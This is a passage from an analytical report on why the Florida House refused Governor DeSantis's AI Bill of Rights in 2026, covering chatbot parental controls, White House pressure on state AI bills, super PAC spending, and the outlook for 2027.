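The bill neither required nor forbade such a review. It called for a "timely" alert whenever a child expressed a wish or intent to harm themselves or others. Read literally, that includes a boy who writes in passing annoyance that he is going to kill his brother. A company worried about penalties of up to $50,000 would probably have sent too many alerts, and parents who get many false alerts may stop reading them.

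An accurate alert helps only if the parent responds well. Some of the children most drawn to warm chatbots in Kim's study had poor relationships with their families, so an alert might go to the person they least want to tell. Still, a parent who knows that a child has talked about suicide can remove a gun from the house or call a doctor. The case for the alerts rests more on that reasoning than on measured results.

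### What companies had already done

OpenAI's controls resemble the bill's in many ways, but they give teenagers more say.

| | Florida's bill | OpenAI's controls |
|---|---|---|
| Getting started | A parent must consent to the account | Parent and teenager agree to link their accounts |
| Ending supervision | The child can have the account closed | The teenager can unlink, and the parent is told |
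| Conversations | The parent can get copies of all of them | In an emergency, the parent gets only what is needed to protect the teenager |
| Time | Daily limits, and limits on days and hours | Quiet hours |
| Alerts | When a child expresses a wish or intent to harm themselves or others | When reviewers see acute distress; since July 2026, also when OpenAI bans the account for violent activity |

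The controls also let parents turn off ChatGPT's memory, which the bill didn't require even though memory was part of its definition of a companion.

OpenAI's example makes it harder to argue that the bill's controls and alerts were impractical, at least for a large company. A law would still not be redundant, because a teenager can refuse to link accounts with a parent, OpenAI can change its policy, and other companies may offer no such controls.

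According to *Three in ten U.S. teens use AI chatbots every day*, Character.AI, the company that Garcia sued, stopped offering its chatbots to minors and gave them "Stories" instead, a product closer to a choose-your-own-adventure game. This went further than the bill, so the consent rule would have added little on that service unless the company let minors use its chatbots again.

California's chatbot law may provide better evidence on some of this, but companies don't have to start filing annual reports under it until July 2027.

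## What explains the House's refusal

The best-supported explanation is that Perez thought the federal government should set AI policy, although he usually argued this by citing what President Trump wanted. His feud with DeSantis probably made him less willing to look for a compromise. The White House reportedly contacted him about the bill, but he had already stated his position publicly. Campaign money is the weakest explanation, because the one large payment on record went to support a candidate for governor, and an industry group endorsed Perez only after the House had let the bill die once.

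### Perez's view before the lobbying

The dates support Perez's account of himself. He sent his memo about Artificial Intelligence Week on November 18, 2025, roughly two weeks before DeSantis announced his proposal. By the end of December, he had said that states should stay out of national technology policy. Reports first emerged in February that the White House had contacted him and that a pro-AI group planned to spend heavily in Florida.

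In his memo, Perez showed more curiosity about AI than hostility to state laws. He wrote that AI "may open new economic vistas" but also mentioned abuse and harm to education, according to *Florida House to Assess Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence on State* (Costeines, 2025). He clearly opposed a state framework only in December, after DeSantis had made his proposal and while Trump was publicly demanding a single national rule.

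The dates make it unlikely that private lobbying led Perez to his position, but they don't show whether he acted from a belief in federal authority or from loyalty to Trump. His spokeswoman combined the two in February when she told The Daily Signal that he believed states "should not interfere" with Trump's ability to lead on the issue. Nothing Perez said in public shows whether he would have kept his objection if Trump had asked states to regulate chatbots.

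### The White House and other Republican states

In February, The Daily Signal was the first to report, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the bill. The report did not name the officials involved or give a date for the contact. An unnamed White House official replied that the administration supported AI regulation that protects minors and called any reporting otherwise "fatally flawed", but did not directly deny the contact.

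A source close to House leadership told the same outlet that Perez had opposed the bill before he heard from the White House. The source had an obvious reason to make the Speaker look independent, but the claim fits what Perez had said in December. In April, WLRN reported as fact that the administration had reached out to Perez, but added no evidence.

The Florida account is believable because the White House intervened in other Republican states that winter and spring, where the evidence is better. The evidence for Utah is a letter quoted in Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill*. Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* covers Tennessee and Nebraska. Mitchell (2026) interviewed the Missouri sponsor for *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI*.

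| State and bill | What the White House did | Evidence | What happened to the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah: safety and child-protection plans from leading AI developers | Wrote on February 12 that it was "categorically opposed" | The letter itself | Died in the session |
| Tennessee: safety and transparency duties, with protections for children | Phoned the sponsor on April 7 | The sponsor, Senator Ken Yager, speaking publicly that day | Yager cut it back to cover only chatbots |
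| Nebraska: risk management and transparency for AI developers | Asked lawmakers for changes | Unnamed sources | Lawmakers narrowed it to chatbots |
| Missouri: liability for harm that AI systems cause | Told the sponsor it was too broad and some penalties "a bit steep" | The sponsor, Senator Joe Nicola | Stalled in floor debate; Nicola was on his 11th draft by April 10 |
| Florida: the AI Bill of Rights | Contacted Perez and his staff about opposing it | Unnamed sources | Died in the House twice |

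The Utah letter probably had the largest effect. An unnamed source told Axios that a White House official had said nothing the bill's sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, could do would make the official happy. Fiefia confirmed on the record that he had talked with the White House and that they "did not fully align". Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that wanted the bill, said the White House's memo had caused enough confusion to doom the bill, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*. Fifty Republican state lawmakers then wrote to Trump objecting to this kind of pressure.

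In Missouri, two Republicans held up a bill by Nicola, a fellow Republican, before the White House had said anything to him, because they feared losing almost $90 million in federal broadband funds under Trump's executive order. Nicola says he then phoned the White House himself to argue for the bill, although Mitchell's article presents the White House as the caller. The order could evidently discourage a state bill without a call from any official. Perez doesn't appear to have cited the broadband money as a reason for his refusal.

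Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a group that favors the state laws, told The Daily Signal that the White House wanted as few strict laws in Republican states as possible because such laws would make a weak national standard harder to pass. This is an outsider's guess about motives, but it would explain why officials got involved in states that Trump had won.

Florida still differs from Utah, where the White House had to turn Fiefia's colleagues against his bill. Perez already opposed the Florida bill, so a call to him might have strengthened his resolve or given him political cover, but it did not have to change his mind.

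The outcome in Tennessee also suggests that White House pressure doesn't fully explain the refusal. After Yager amended the bill there at the White House's suggestion, what remained was about chatbots, as was the strictest part of Florida's bill. By April, the Florida House could have cut the bill down to its rules on children's accounts and reasonably argued that the White House accepted bills of that kind elsewhere. No House leader is reported to have proposed this.

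### What the super PAC spent in Florida

The money came from Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes stricter regulation of AI companies. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates' campaigns. Leading the Future's backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to WYSU (2026) and Suncoast Searchlight's *Sarasota’s property appraiser is moving millions from AI moguls* (2026).

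Its reported activity in Florida went as follows:

- **About early February:** NBC News' *Super PAC backed by AI titans pledges $5 million* reported that the group was preparing to spend about $5 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman, become governor. It was the group's first state-level race.
- **March 4:** The group gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee formed the month before.
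- **Later in March:** American Mission Florida put $2 million into advertisements for Donalds.
- **April 23:** The group endorsed Perez and two other Florida House members, Sam Garrison and Fiona McFarland.

The super PAC's own filing with federal election officials supports the March figure. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) covers January through March and lists $13.35 million in spending:

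- contributions to other political committees: $10 million
- operating costs: about $350,000
- other disbursements, the category that includes donations to state committees: $3 million

The last figure matches the gift that Suncoast Searchlight reported. A direct donation to a Florida lawmaker's state committee would normally fall in the same category, but the $3 million for American Mission Florida accounts for that category's entire total. The filing therefore shows no payment by the super PAC itself to support Perez before the House refused the bill in March. Affiliated groups can spend separately, so the filing doesn't rule out help from them.

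WLRN's April report that Donalds had "received a $5 million donation" the month before was not quite right. The group had promised to spend $5 million in total, $3 million had moved by then, and that money went to a committee supporting Donalds, not to Donalds himself. The committee listed a Staples store in Tallahassee as its address, and its chairman is the property appraiser of Sarasota County.

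The $3 million arrived on the same day that the Senate first passed the bill and Perez told reporters that stalled bills would not come up. No reporting connects these events. Donalds, a member of the US House, had no vote in the Florida Legislature, but state lawmakers had reason to stay on good terms with him because he was the favorite to be their next governor.

The endorsement is more directly relevant, but it came seven weeks after Perez had said he would not bring up the bill. It can't have caused the March refusal unless he expected it, and there is no report that anyone promised it to him. The timing looks bad at first because The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future wades into first set of state legislative races* (2026) reported the endorsement five days before the special session opened and eight days after DeSantis had added AI to the call. But in April Perez gave much the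 same reasons as before.

Perez was also one of 18 Republicans in eight states on the list, which suggests a national campaign more than a reward for one vote. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) quotes Zac Moffatt, one of the group's strategists, as saying at the time that "states play a critical role in getting this right". His statement is odd because the group was endorsing a Speaker who wanted his state to stay out of the issue.

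Public First Action, a group that favors AI safety rules and gets money from the AI company Anthropic, joined a rival industry group in supporting Donalds for governor. It began spending for him in mid-July, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026). Its advertisement praised him for standing "against Washington" to protect children from AI. Donalds's spokesman, Gates McGavick, denied that either group could influence him. Because the two groups want opposite laws, their spending is a poor guide to what Donalds will do.

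### The feud with DeSantis

Perez and DeSantis had been fighting since the start of 2025. That January, DeSantis called lawmakers into a special session on immigration. They closed it almost at once, opened their own, overrode one of his budget vetoes, and passed a bill that put the agriculture commissioner in charge of state immigration enforcement instead of the governor. DeSantis threatened to veto the bill, and in February the two sides agreed on a version that he signed.

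The next fight was over taxes and the budget. Perez wanted a permanent cut in the state sales tax, while DeSantis wanted to cut property taxes and said the House's plan would be dead on arrival. The regular session ended in May without a budget, and lawmakers did not pass one until June.

Relations between Perez and DeSantis were still poor midway through the 2026 session. FOX 13's *Florida AI legislation update* reported that Perez had vowed the House would no longer be a "rubber stamp" for the governor, and that "bad blood" between the two men was affecting property taxes and the budget as well as AI.

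The vaccine bill is the best evidence that the feud mattered. Perez turned away both of the governor's bills together in April, but his argument about federal authority over AI didn't apply to the vaccine bill, since states decide which vaccines children need for school. However, the vaccine bill had many opponents, even in the Senate, and a Speaker on excellent terms with DeSantis might still have avoided it.

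Perez did not block everything DeSantis wanted. The House passed the governor's congressional map the day after refusing his other two requests, and in 2025 it bargained with him over immigration until both sides had a law they could accept. But it never made a counteroffer on the AI bill. Perez's objection to the bill may not have come from his feud with DeSantis, but the feud gave him little reason to help the governor by working around it.

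### Why the House accepted the data center bill

DeSantis argued for his data center plan by warning that utilities might make residents pay for the power plants and lines that very large data centers need. The House and Senate both backed bills that would make these data centers cover their own utility costs and preserve local governments' authority over them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration* (2026).

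The proposal would also have stopped local governments from signing nondisclosure agreements with data center developers. Such agreements can keep residents from learning who wants to build near them. The Senate weakened the bill by removing that ban on the last day of the regular session, and the House was not the governor's main obstacle to passing it.

Bloomberg Government wrote ten days later that "a final deal has been elusive", but the measure on utility costs passed both chambers. In July, Jacksonville Today (2026) described the measure as a way to keep residents from paying more for utilities and listed it alongside Florida's law on AI in political advertisements.

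House leaders evidently did not think everything connected with AI should be left to the federal government. Data centers use local land, water and power, which states and counties have always regulated. Leek, the AI bill's sponsor, made a similar distinction, telling Bloomberg Government that states needed a significant say in where data centers go, while a national standard might suit other aspects of how they operate.

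The data center bill also happened to fit Trump's position better than the AI Bill of Rights did. Trump was promoting a pledge by large technology companies to supply their own electricity for data centers, and he had told advisers in an executive order not to propose preempting most state laws on data center infrastructure.

Comparing the three bills helps to separate the explanations.

| The House's decision | Perez's view of federal authority | White House pressure | Industry money | Feud with DeSantis |
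|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the AI bill | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Refused the vaccine bill | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it | Doesn't explain it | Fits |
| Passed the data center bill | Fits, because siting and utilities are local matters | Fits, because Trump also wanted companies to supply their own power | Fits poorly, because the industry disliked Florida's approach | Fits poorly, because DeSantis wanted the bill |

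No single explanation fits all three decisions. Perez's view of federal authority explains the decisions on both AI bills, but the vaccine bill may have failed for separate reasons. The industry's dislike of the data center bill should not be exaggerated, since a spokesman for the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, complained about DeSantis's whole approach rather than that bill in particular. Still, if the technology industry had controlled the House through its money, that bill would have been an obvious one to stop.

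### What Garrison's election as Speaker shows

After the House refused in April, a Florida Republican operative suggested that DeSantis could wait until November, when Perez would no longer be Speaker, and call another special session. Brodeur, who sponsored the bill in April, said it was "probably dead" for now but expected lawmakers to return to the subject every year, according to *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (Mitchell, 2026).

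Garrison took over as Speaker on November 17. In his first speech, he warned the House about AI systems that improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer understand or control them, according to Focal News' *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026). He said many in the technology industry expected such systems within a year or two. "This is not science fiction," he told members. He also asked them, "what are we doing? Are we AI's tool or is it ours?"

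He also created an Advanced Technology & Digital Security Committee to study AI and oversee the state's technology services. *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) contrasted his call for urgency with the House's deference to Washington over the previous two years.

Perez may not have been the only obstacle. He and Garrison belong to the same party, and the same super PAC endorsed them both on the same day. The endorsement did not stop Garrison from calling for urgency on AI, which is another reason to doubt that it explains Perez's refusal.

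But Garrison had not always sounded like this. According to Jacksonville Today's *Rep. Garrison predicts AI debate as legislative session begins* (2026), he said in an interview recorded on December 29, 2025, that DeSantis had "some very, very good points" about AI but that he wasn't sure whether he agreed with him. In April, much like Perez, he hoped the federal government would take the lead. If Garrison had been Speaker that spring, the bill might well have died anyway.

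Garrison's earlier caution may have been partly a courtesy to Speaker Perez. As the incoming Speaker, he had good reasons not to contradict Perez in public, and he had told WUSF (2025) that they had "a very close relationship". He was also an ally of DeSantis, so he had no feud with the governor to continue. But he could also have changed his mind because of the many events between April and November.

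Uthmeier had sued OpenAI in June. In September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, called for solutions on AI but said Congress would not take the lead (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). That undercut Perez's main reason for waiting. Later that month, Trump and his Cabinet met AI industry leaders at the White House, a meeting Johnson thought would be remembered as historic (Turton, 2026, *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*).

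AI had become an election issue in Florida too. David Jolly, the Democratic candidate for governor, promised to pause new data centers (Saunders, 2026, *David Jolly, Byron Donalds turn AI data centers into Florida campaign battleground*). Republicans narrowly held the governor's office in November, and the Democratic caucus in the state House grew from 33 members in January to 50. But Democrats campaigned mostly on the cost of living, so the result can't easily be read as a vote on chatbots.

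Garrison's speech suggests that House Republicans had no fixed objection to state action on AI. Their silence in April is weak evidence of what they thought, given the Speaker's power over them. But so much was changing at once that the speech can't show how much of the refusal was due to Perez personally.

### Prospects for 2027

In the reported remarks from his speech, Garrison did not promise to pass the AI Bill of Rights or any rule on parental consent. A lawmaker worried about self-improving AI might want safety requirements for the companies that build the most advanced models, and the Senate's bill had none. Garrison could keep his promise of urgency without regulating children's chatbot accounts.

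The new Senate President, Jim Boyd, a Republican from Bradenton, mostly emphasized affordability. *Affordability, artificial intelligence and more* (Soule, 2026) lists AI among the two new leaders' priorities for the next two years. Boyd did not vote against the bill in March or April, and the Senate passed it 37–1, so a new version is unlikely to fail there.

Donalds defeated Jolly and will become governor on January 5. His record on AI is mixed:

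- In March he signed a pledge for guardrails and parental oversight of AI in classrooms, according to Moms for Liberty's *Parental rights and public safety define Byron Donalds’ bid for Florida governor*.
- On June 1 he broke with Trump over who should regulate AI, according to Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026).
- In July he announced a federal bill to make data centers get their electricity and water privately, Brown (2026) reported for the Associated Press.
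- After the election he repeated a campaign promise: "If a local community says no data center, then no data center."

The last of these may be tested early in Auburndale, in central Florida, where residents are fighting a proposed data center, according to *Byron Donalds may soon face first big test as Florida governor* (Commander, 2026). Donalds does not appear to have said whether he would sign the Senate's chatbot rules. Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, expects him to focus more on affordability and education than DeSantis did, according to *How Byron Donalds Could Change Florida Compared to Ron DeSantis* (Commander, 2026).

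Byron Donalds should at least start on better terms with the Legislature. Garrison and Boyd both endorsed him before the election, according to his campaign's *Florida’s Incoming Senate President and House Speaker Endorse Byron Donalds*.

As of early December, there were no reports of anyone filing a successor to the AI Bill of Rights for 2027, or a bill containing the criminal penalties that Uthmeier proposed in September. Lawmakers will first hold a special session on a property tax amendment that voters approved in November, which Garrison called the biggest fiscal challenge Florida has faced in a generation. The next regular session opens in March, two months after DeSantis leaves office.
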